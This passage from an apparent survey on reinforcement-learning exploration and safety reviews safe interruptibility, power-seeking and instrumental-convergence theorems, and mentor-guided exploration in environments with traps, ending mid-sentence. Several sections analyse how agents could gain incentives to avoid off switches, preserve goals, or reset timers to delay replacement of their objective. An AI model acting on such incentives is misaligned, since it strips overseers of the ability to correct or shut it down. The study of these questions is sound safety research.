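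Pîslar and colleagues' agent adds up the rewards from the next five steps and uses an estimate for the rest. If it enters novelty mode on the second step and loses points on the third, an uncorrected target would count that loss against the action it took before the switch. In their novelty experiments, the researchers prevented this by ending the sum at the first action that was not the best one for the task. They later found that the agent scored just as well without the correction, but the score does not show whether the agent had begun to avoid switching to novelty mode.

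Diaz-Bone and colleagues took a similar precaution. They estimated task value as if the task policy would choose the next action, because they reasoned that the exploration policy's choice would distort the estimate.

An agent that learns as if it will always stay in control has no reason to resist a switch to its novelty mode, but it also has no reason to prepare for one, for example by stepping back from a ledge first. A Sarsa agent that sometimes falls after such a switch learns to keep away from the ledge, which is what we would want in that case.

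### Agents that foresee the switch

*New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the result as a new angle on corrigibility, which means building agents that do not resist correction. Q-learning avoids the problem because of how it calculates its estimates, so the result may not extend to agents that learn in other ways. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. PPO, which Burda and colleagues used with RND, is one such algorithm.

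Planning alone does not give an agent a reason to resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of their result for an idealised planner that can learn to act well in any deterministic, computable environment. The planner remains safely interruptible because interruptions change its actions from outside, and it plans as if it will keep following its own policy.

The guarantee no longer applies if the planner's model of the world includes the switch. Suppose such an agent maximizes only task reward and predicts that a period of novelty-seeking would reduce that reward by 2 points. If preventing the switch would reduce it by only 0.5, prevention is the better plan. Unlike a shutdown, exploration may lead to higher rewards later, so a far-sighted agent could have a reason to accept it. But an agent whose objective covers only the current episode has no such reason if those rewards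 come only in later episodes.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open the related case of an agent that knows it will be interrupted, for instance at 2 a.m. every night. People would want the agent to put its work in order first without trying to prevent the interruption, and Orseau and Armstrong say this may require a completely different solution.

Training can also adapt a policy to a coming change of objective without any planning. Cho and Tran (2026) do this on purpose in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*. They make several copies of a base policy and update each one a few times using only an exploration reward. They then measure how well the copies do at the task and adjust the base policy so that future copies do better. In an illustration with two parameters, the task's best point is (0, 0) and the exploration reward's best point is (0, −2). The base policy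 has to settle at a positive value of the second parameter so that the exploration updates carry its copy to (0, 0). It thus learns to compensate for the substitute objective. Safe interruptibility is meant to prevent such compensation, but it is harmless here because the designers use the copy as the final policy.

Pîslar and colleagues' agent has no model of its switching rule and no action that turns the rule off. A planner that modeled an informed trigger could make switches less likely even without such an action, by staying where it can predict its rewards. The adaptive threshold would partly counteract this, because it would fall as the agent's surprises became smaller, allowing smaller surprises to trigger a switch.

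## What most random reward functions make an agent do

An agent that foresees a switch to novelty-seeking may have a reason to prevent it. A randomly drawn goal can also create such reasons. Random draws favour no outcome on average, but an agent pursues one draw at a time, and draws that favour very different outcomes can favour the same first step, such as staying switched on.

### One off switch and nine other endings

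Suppose an agent must first choose between letting a person switch it off and staying on. "Off" is an end state, which the agent never leaves. If it stays on, it can go to any one of k other end states. The designers draw a reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent goes to the state with the highest reward.

All k + 1 end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent stays on in a fraction of draws equal to

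k / (k + 1)

This fraction is 90% when k is 9. It is the same if the designers pick one end state at random as the destination. An agent that chooses by coin toss stays on only half the time. If it faces the choice ten times in a row, the probability that it is still on at the end is 1/1,024, whereas an agent with a fixed reward function picks the same option each time.

The agent stays on because nine of the ten possible best endings require it, even though the designers did not reward survival. Likewise, only one random goal in ten would send a competent agent to any other particular end state, such as a pit with no way out. Random goals therefore tend to keep an agent out of any given end state, which is good if that state is a pit but bad if it is an off switch. Tossing a coin to choose actions is so much worse at avoiding the end state here because the off switch is only one step away,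 while the trap in the corridor was distant.

### The theorem and its symmetry condition

The example illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that the same means help achieve many different final goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a version of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom's list of common means includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources.

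Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this thesis into theorems about reinforcement learning. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging over reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

Here V*(s) is the return that the best policy earns from state s. The formula subtracts the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can step directly into any of nine end states has a power of 0.9, the average of the highest of nine draws.

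The theorem compares two actions, a and b, by the futures they make available. A future is a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. The options after a "contain a copy" of those after b if swapping some pairs of states turns every future available after b into one available after a. The agent must also have no way from its current state to the states that follow either action except by taking a or b. Under these conditions, of all the ways to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many make a the better action as make b the better action. This holds for any reward function and discount factor. If b also never leads back to the current state, at least as many arrangements make a lead to more power as make b lead to more power.

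The proof pairs each reward function that makes "off" the best end state with one that favours staying on, by swapping the rewards of "off" and one of the other nine end states. Different reward functions have different partners, so those that favour "off" cannot be in the majority.

Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so Turner and colleagues prove a result that depends only on where the agent can end up. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. If there are at least two states where such an agent could remain forever, then for most reward functions, settling in any particular one of them is not optimal. An off state is one of these, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, avoiding an adjacent ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most are unrelated to eating pellets.

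The theorem does not imply that more power is always better. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is best for two thirds of reward functions. The first state gives access to everything the second does and more, but going there is usually a detour. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

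The share of random rewards that make the agent stay on depends on how the designers draw them. Random Latent Exploration draws weights for features rather than a separate reward for each state, so similar states get similar rewards. Suppose the only feature has a value of −1 when the agent is off and values between 0 and 1 in the nine other end states. A negative weight makes "off" the best end state and a positive weight makes one of the others best, so the agent stays on in only half of the draws, however many other end states there are. If "off" instead had a value in the middle of the range, the agent would always stay on. The 90% figure therefore applies to independent rewards or uniformly chosen destinations, and other random goals need their own calculation.

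### Agents that have to learn

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Suppose each parameter setting that leads an agent to outcome A can be rearranged in n ways that lead to an outcome in group B, and all the resulting settings are different. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

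The simplest example has three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit in four. Twice as many assignments favour survival because death's top value can be swapped with either fruit's value. The off-switch example allows nine such swaps, so the ratio is nine to one.

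Many kinds of decision-making satisfy the condition. An agent that picks a final outcome at random and then brings it about satisfies it, but one that always picks the same outcome does not. Turner and Tadepalli note that picking a random outcome differs from acting randomly at every step, just as driving to a random destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random.

These tendencies also depend on how well the agent explores. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for keys, swords and other items cannot make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword, and that each item has a different positive reward. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay there. Swapping the two rewards makes it leave, so at least half of the ways to assign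 such rewards will send it out of the room. Methods that help an agent explore also give it more outcomes to choose from, which strengthens this tendency.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether training changes the conclusion. They assume that the agent learns a goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the agent may learn to seek either the coin or the end of the level. Training doesn't determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, and those are the rewards that matter when the agent reaches a new place where it can choose to shut down.

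The proof again swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state, but here the agent receives the shutdown reward only once and can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If, for n such states, repeated visits are worth more than a single visit after discounting, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

The discount factor determines which states count. If the agent reaches a state after d steps and stays there, its discounted number of visits is

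γᵈ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.5, this exceeds 1 only for states one step away. With γ at 0.9, it exceeds 1 for states up to 22 steps away, and with γ at 0.99, up to 459. A far-sighted agent therefore has more alternatives to shutdown that are worth pursuing.

Krakovna and Kramar make the strong assumptions that rewards are never negative, that the agent cannot return from the new place to any state it visited in training, and that training selects at random from all the compatible goals. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, which Turner has questioned. In a note to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" loosely for what a trained agent pursues. They cite Turner's essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that rewards change a network during training but do not ensure that it will pursue reward in unfamiliar situations.

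This doubt also applies to an agent that has trained on random reward functions and receives the current one as an input. The theorems describe the best behaviour for each function, but a trained network may instead repeat behaviour that worked for the functions it was trained on. Only a test can show whether it avoids an off switch.

### Objectives that end early

A substitute objective usually lasts for a limited time, which can remove the agent's incentive to stay switched on. In the extreme case, the discount factor is 0 and the agent considers only the next state. Turner and colleagues observe that if states have independent rewards from the same distribution, either of two possible next states is equally likely to have the higher reward, regardless of which states can be reached from them.

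To see the effect of a longer limit, put the nine other end states 20 steps away and let the agent's objective last 10 steps. The rewards are equally likely to be positive or negative, and an agent that reaches no end state in time gets 0. None of the nine is within reach, so the agent stays on only if the reward for "off" is negative, which is half the time. If m of the nine are close enough to reach, "off" is best only when its reward is positive and higher than the other m. The probability of this is

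(1 − (1/2)ᵐ⁺¹) / (m + 1)

| Other end states within reach | Draws in which the agent stays on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 9 | 90% |

A short time limit makes an agent less likely to resist shutdown, but it may also make the agent more likely to damage itself, because it removes the agent's reason to stay out of a pit. If all rewards are positive and the pit is the only end state within reach, the agent goes there under every reward function drawn. Getting stuck at the end of its ten steps doesn't reduce its reward, even though its designers lose the robot.

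The agent again has an incentive to stay on if it can prolong its objective. Suppose it can reset the timer without penalty, and its return includes everything it earns until the timer runs out. It can then reach the nine distant end states again, and it stays on under about 90% of the random reward functions. In almost all of these cases it also resets the timer, because doing so helps with many different objectives, even though none of the reward functions rewards the reset itself.

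Whether the agent has an incentive to reset the timer depends on what it maximises. If its return covers a fixed ten steps, a reset adds nothing. But if its reward function has no time limit and the designers replace it after ten steps, an agent that foresees the replacement could gain a lot by delaying it. The safely interruptible agents of Orseau and Armstrong have no reason to delay the replacement, but they plan as if they had time to reach all nine end states, so they avoid the off switch for 90% of randomly drawn reward functions.

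Philosophers disagree about whether agents should be expected to preserve their goals in general. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds some tendency to do so even among agents with random desires. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, gives a simple case in which an agent will later choose between X and Y, and can first accept new desires that would make it choose Y. An agent that prefers X would lose by accepting them, while one that already prefers Y would lose nothing. So if random agents care only about X and Y, some have a reason to keep their desires and none has a reason to change them.

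In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to a goal it has. In practice, however, what software does depends on how it calculates its choices. A planner that evaluates the whole future with its present reward function will usually give a low score to futures in which it pursues a different goal.

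### Useful things that agents do not pursue

Critics of instrumental convergence also object to assuming that an agent will do something because it would help. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people do not try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on its drawbacks and on the alternatives.

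Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a random number to every way the world could turn out. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. In a one-off decision, any two acts are then equally likely to be the better one. With n acts to choose from, each has at least a (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is at least 25% for three acts.

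This is consistent with the off-switch example, where the agent prefers to stay on under 90% of reward functions because it can choose among the nine other end states later. Suppose instead that if the agent stays on, chance picks one of the nine. The agent then compares the reward for "off" with the average reward of the nine. If the rewards are distributed symmetrically, each is higher half the time, and the preference for staying on disappears.

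Gallow accepts that later choices matter, at least for an agent that can commit to a plan. In one example, the agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once it takes one. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others wait, so an agent with random desires will probably wait. But Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, if desires are normally distributed. With three acts, for example, the most predictable one is best about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent running may leave more to chance than shutting it down. When an act both offers more choices later and has less predictable results, Gallow does not know which bias would be stronger. The paper concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

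The independence assumption may be wrong, because an agent would probably value similar worlds similarly. But dropping the assumption doesn't support the general prediction that agents will stay on, because related rewards can make staying on either more or less likely, as the single-feature example showed.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also objects that these arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and considers accounts based on probability and on fit. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, then disabling an off switch promotes an agent's goal of reaching its destination if someone was about to press the switch. If nobody was, disabling it makes no difference, and the time spent may even reduce the chance of success. Whether an act promotes a goal therefore depends on what we compare it with. This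 matters more for informal arguments than for the theorems, which specify the agent's options and compare their expected returns. An agent with a random reward function also has an explicit number to maximise, but its designers still need to know what would happen if it left the switch alone.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that certain things would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue those things, and that many will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money helps with most people's goals, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the third claim, and that the theorems do not establish it. An agent that resists shutdown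 is a catastrophic threat only if it is also doing something catastrophic, and keeping its own options open is far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

Thorstad also challenges the use of state counts to predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would send the agent to Dreamland. If this worked, shutdown avoidance would be easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all these states as much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

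Substitute objectives can produce either outcome, depending on how the designers draw the rewards. If they draw rewards independently for 81 Dreamland states and nine other end states, the best state is in Dreamland in 90% of draws. If the rewards depend on features that are the same throughout Dreamland, the 81 states count as one, and the designers gain nothing from the extra states.

Thorstad's last objection is that how an agent's values could be rearranged is little evidence of what that agent will do. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in theory have had these values the other way round, but was never likely to. Similarly, an agent that has learned human values may be very unlikely to have acquired most of the arrangements the theorems count. He adds that language models already show considerable moral understanding, though experiments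 with assigned goals are needed to see how far this governs their actions.

This is a good objection to applying the theorems to an agent whose designers have trained it carefully on human values. It is much weaker for random exploration goals, because the designers do draw these at random. If they use independent rewards, every arrangement is equally likely. Such an agent also has no other values to hold it back, unlike the person who won't rob a bank, unless its designers keep the task reward in the sum or add a separate constraint. The remaining worry is fairly modest. A competent agent may avoid an off switch or keep its current goal in place for longer, but the theorems do not show that it would try to take over anything.

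### What a qualified defence can show

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions about what agents want. Its agents maximise expected utility in a finite sequence of choices and chance events. Their goals are random in that every way of assigning a given set of utilities to the outcomes is equally likely, no range of utilities is ruled out, and the agents almost never value all outcomes equally.

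Each position in such a decision gives the agent a set of lotteries it can bring about (probability distributions over outcomes), and Tarsney compares positions by these sets. If one position offers every lottery another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If its set extends the other's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. More money or computing power might have roughly this effect by improving the chance of success at whatever the agent attempts.

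Real choices usually open some options and close others, so Tarsney also compares positions after relabelling the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. The random agent is still more likely to choose one position over another if the first position's set extends a relabelled version of the second's in every direction, but the two may be equally likely if the first set only contains the relabelled one.

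He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. With ten outcomes, compare two positions:

- In the first, the agent eliminates one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
- In the second, it raises one outcome's probability to 1/4, and the other nine have a probability of 1/12 each.

An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, such as one told only to avoid a single place, prefers the first position, which guarantees it a utility of 1, compared with 11/12 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, such as one given a random destination, prefers the second position, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. The two agents could therefore seek different kinds of power, even if their designers chose the destination and the place to avoid in the same way.

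Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power unless pursuing it had serious downsides or the alternative was already very good. Instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. One agent can also have power without reducing another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggests, each has complete power over the order.

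He doesn't argue that future AI systems will have anything like random goals, which limits what his results can predict about those systems. This limit doesn't apply to agents that explore by pursuing goals their designers draw at random. But these agents can be competent without any prospect of near-absolute power, and in that case his results support predictions only about choices where one option clearly keeps more possibilities open than another.

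### Random rewards as a restraint

Random reward functions can also make an agent more cautious. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a method called attainable utility preservation. The agent earns its task reward but pays a penalty for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Apart from a scaling factor, it maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

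Here R is the task reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ is the return the agent could get for auxiliary reward function i if it took the action and then did its best for that function. The agent needs only to estimate these returns, not to pursue the auxiliary functions.

Turner found that this method made agents cautious but effective in small grid worlds, even when the auxiliary reward functions were random and so contained no information about what the designers wanted. The method also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules make patterns grow and change. There, it did not reduce performance on the intended task.

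Random reward functions can penalise serious accidents more than minor changes for the same reason that they favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can reach ten end states, each with an independent auxiliary reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, the best of the ten is worth 0.909. Losing access to one of them lowers this average to 0.9, a change of 0.009. An accident that leaves the agent stuck in a single arbitrary end state lowers it to 0.5, a change of 0.409. The penalty for the accident is about 45 times larger, even though nobody told the agent which end states matter.

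The penalty uses the absolute difference, so it also discourages an agent from gaining power. If someone is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it with an average value of 0.5. Disabling the switch would raise this to 0.909, and the penalty for that is as large as the penalty for the accident. This result depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing. If doing nothing would leave the agent on, the penalty discourages it from switching itself off.

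Designers could subtract the same penalty from a substitute objective. An agent with a random destination would then have a reason to avoid breaking things on the way, even with its task reward switched off. The network of Matthews and colleagues, which learns about hundreds of goals from each step, could supply the estimates this requires with little extra computation. But the penalty covers only changes in what the agent itself can achieve, so an action that hurts someone without affecting the agent's options may go unpenalized. The penalty also depends on the agent's estimates, and an agent that has never seen a pit, or anything like one, may not expect to lose its options by falling in.

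## Exploring an environment with traps

An agent that knows nothing about pits may have to fall into one to learn what they do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. It gets only one try, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result.

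An agent can still do well if its environment has no traps, or if it can learn about them without entering them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents with neither advantage. They proved that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent that is guaranteed to become optimal eventually will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

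### What counts as becoming optimal

The theorem covers agents that must cope with any computable environment, which roughly means any world that a computer program could simulate. Such a world need not have a finite number of states, and it never resets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are rescaled so that earning 1 on every step has a value of 1. V* is the value of the best policy from the agent's present position, and V is the value of the agent's own policy from there. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards:

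- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V approaches 0 in every environment of the class.
- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of V* − V over all steps so far approaches 0 in every environment of the class.

A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

Both standards measure the agent's performance only from its current situation onward. If it walks into a trap where every reward is 0, then V* and V are both 0 from then on, and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out and thought it unavoidable. The standards therefore don't penalize past disasters, but the theorem shows that meeting the standards is still dangerous.

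### Why the agent tries everything

The proof for strongly optimal agents first shows that they never permanently give up on any plan. Suppose an agent stopped trying some plan, such as walking north for 20 steps from a place it keeps returning to. There is a second world that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but where one more attempt would earn a reward of 1 on every later step. This world is also computable, so the agent must become optimal there too. But because it never makes the attempt, it has the same experiences as in the real world and its value stays below 1 when it could have been 1, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore carry out every computable plan, of any length, infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

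Now suppose that the agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, in the sense that some plan would do so with a probability of at least p each time. It will try that plan again and again, and the probability of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − p)ⁿ

which approaches 0. With p at 1%, the agent has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand attempts. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunities stop coming. For weakly optimal agents the result is slightly weaker, and covers only opportunities that keep making up a positive share of all steps.

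Cohen and colleagues leave the meaning of "destroyed" open, because the proof works for any event. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. "Incapacitated" means that the agent can no longer end up destroyed. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself, and they note that people can harm themselves even with a pen. The term fits less well if designers have deliberately put an agent where it cannot hurt itself. Cohen and colleagues also say that it does not suit a chess program.

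### How much the theorem assumes

The proof requires that no course of action in the real world have a value approaching 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. The agent may still earn the maximum reward often, but not nearly all the time. The assumption is plausible for most open-ended tasks, where even a good agent sometimes fails. It does not hold if designers give the full reward for every step of ordinary success, as they did for the safety policy that kept a cart's pole upright. An agent that knows it is earning the maximum has no reason to explore, but the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

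The demand for optimality in every computable environment is harder to justify, because an agent that meets it must keep testing ideas such as that jumping off a cliff will bring paradise this time. One of the paper's authors remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question. He sensibly gave up on optimality rather than test the idea.

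A Bayesian agent can also choose to stop exploring. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, considers all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected return. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example with a discount factor of 0.9. A safe action always earns 1/2. A second action earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 after that, but there is a 50% chance that it will always earn 0. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the second action already earns 1. Trying it once is then worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns 0, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring for good. It then takes no further risks, though it may never get the higher reward.

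The theorem also sets no limit on how long destruction takes, so it would hold even if destruction took a billion years. Any machine with a constant risk of accidents will break eventually, but the theorem shows that the agent's own exploration leads to this outcome, even in a world where a more cautious agent could survive indefinitely.

### Why occasional random actions are not enough

An epsilon-greedy agent with a fixed ε never becomes optimal, because it never stops taking random actions. Suppose ε instead shrinks over time and equals 1/t at step t. In an example that Lattimore and Hutter use in a proof, "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" earns 0, but a long enough unbroken run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for taking it from then on. If the greedy action is "up" and half of the random actions are "down", the agent takes "down" at step t with probability 1/(2t). These probabilities add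 up to infinity, so it will take "down" infinitely often. But the expected number of times it ever takes "down" twice in a row is

Σ 1/(2t) × 1/(2(t + 1)) = 1/4

It will probably never manage even two in a row, while the example requires 29 if γ is 0.99.

If ε shrinks more slowly, the agent will complete longer runs, but it can still miss rare opportunities. Suppose something useful is possible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With ε at 1/t, the agent will take, on average, only one random action across all those steps. Cohen and colleagues point out that a slower schedule would still miss even rarer opportunities.

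The agents known to meet the standard in general environments explore in sustained runs. Two of them are weakly optimal. One uses posterior sampling and acts on each sampled guess about the world for longer and longer intervals. The other, BayesExp, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough from them. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is strongly optimal and chooses its "expeditions" to yield as much information as possible. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that, at least with computable discounting, no agent can be strongly optimal if its history fully determines its actions. Inq avoids this limit by deciding at random on each step whether to explore.

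This gives some theoretical support to the 2016 warning about coherent exploration. An agent that acts randomly less and less often may never reach a distant trap, for the same reason it may never unlock the reward for "down". But an agent that explores thoroughly enough to find every such reward will also find every trap that stays within reach.

### Ergodicity and the way back

Most theoretical work on exploration assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. This assumption rules out traps. Every mistake is recoverable, so visiting the least-visited states is a sound way to explore. Regularly resetting the environment has much the same effect.

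Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption of ergodicity with the common assumption that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm that relies on normal noise often does only slightly worse when the noise is different, but one that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically in an environment with traps, because it has no reason to avoid them.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces the assumption that an agent can always return to earlier states with a constraint that it explore only in ways that preserve its ability to return to its starting state. An exploration policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could return to that state with a probability of at least δ, given what it believed when it started exploring.

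An agent that knows a way back exists may still get stuck if it can't tell which of two paths is the right one. It can also get stuck if it averages over its beliefs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a slope is climbable. An averaged model treats each attempt as a separate coin toss, so the agent seems certain to get up eventually, but if the slope is too steep, every attempt will fail.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The agent first works out its best route home from every state, then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of return above δ. It replans after every step as it learns more about its surroundings.

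The researchers tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. It explored for 15,000 steps, and the researchers measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
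|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average model with δ at 0.98 learned just as little. Without resets, caution can therefore improve exploration as well as safety. But the rover that learned the most was allowed up to a 30% chance of being unable to return, a risk that few operators of a real Mars rover would accept.

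The guarantee also depends on the agent's initial beliefs and its sensors. The rover started with a satellite map, knew which slopes it could climb, and could measure heights from a distance. Requiring a route home protects only what the definition of a state includes. In this test, the state recorded only the rover's location, so a rover that broke something on the way and then drove home would have counted as safe.

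### Letting a mentor explore

An agent without a map can get its information from someone who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. The rest of the time, it takes whatever actions it expects to earn the most reward.

Mentee has beliefs about its environment and about how the mentor behaves. It estimates how far these beliefs would shift if the mentor took over for m steps, which is its expected information gain. The probability that it defers to the mentor on a given step is

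Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, ηVₘₖ/m)

The sum covers every possible number of mentoring steps m, with k running from 0 to m − 1. Vₘₖ is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, from m steps of mentoring, and η sets how readily Mentee defers. Including the earlier estimates makes it more likely that a useful stretch of mentoring continues to the end. The weights 1/(m²(m + 1)) add up to 1, so the result is always a valid probability.

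Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring approaches 0. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only finite information and cannot keep expecting substantial gains forever. They also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. By then it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own plans did worse. The proofs assume that the mentor's policy is one Mentee considers and that its effective planning horizon stays bounded.

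The guarantee compares Mentee with a mentor starting "from the same position", so if Mentee falls into a trap, it is compared with a mentor in the same trap. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but it can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly expects an unfamiliar action to be safe. It defers to the mentor when it expects to learn something, which often but not always coincides with danger.

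In an experiment, each square of a ten-by-ten grid had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 on every later step. Some squares, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp and the posterior-sampling agent, all of which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, so a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. All four agents were approximations that planned only six steps ahead, and a small grid is easy to explore by moving at random.

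Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps. At that rate, a robot working an eight-hour day would need about half an hour of its mentor's attention, spread over the day. Mentee also lost some reward after the mentor's detours, because it was slow to return to a rewarding square.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better where the mentor can recognise danger in time. But people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and they might not recognise the danger if an agent began one.

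### Asking less and less often

Later algorithms ask a mentor for help when a situation is unfamiliar. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assumed that each step carries some chance of catastrophe and compared the agent's overall chance of avoiding one with the mentor's. They first proved that asking rarely is not enough in general. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many narrow sections, each with its own correct action. Advice about one section gives no information about the next, so an agent that seldom asks must guess in most sections and is often wrong. Each error carries only a small risk, but there are so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would always avoid it.

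The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods, and if advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The second condition, called local generalisation, means that using advice from a situation at distance x adds at most Lx to the risk, for some constant L. The algorithm normally follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but it asks for help if the mentor has never recommended the guessed action in a similar enough situation. As the planned number of steps grows, both the share of steps on which it asks for help and the total added risk of catastrophe approach 0.

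The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with traps. It measures regret by running the agent and the mentor separately from the same start. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is almost the maximum possible, whereas the mistake would not affect whether the agent counts as asymptotically optimal. It proves that the average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks questions both approach 0. An agent that is almost as good as its mentor at avoiding harmful transitions will tend to end up in states almost as good as the mentor's.

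The added risk is at most

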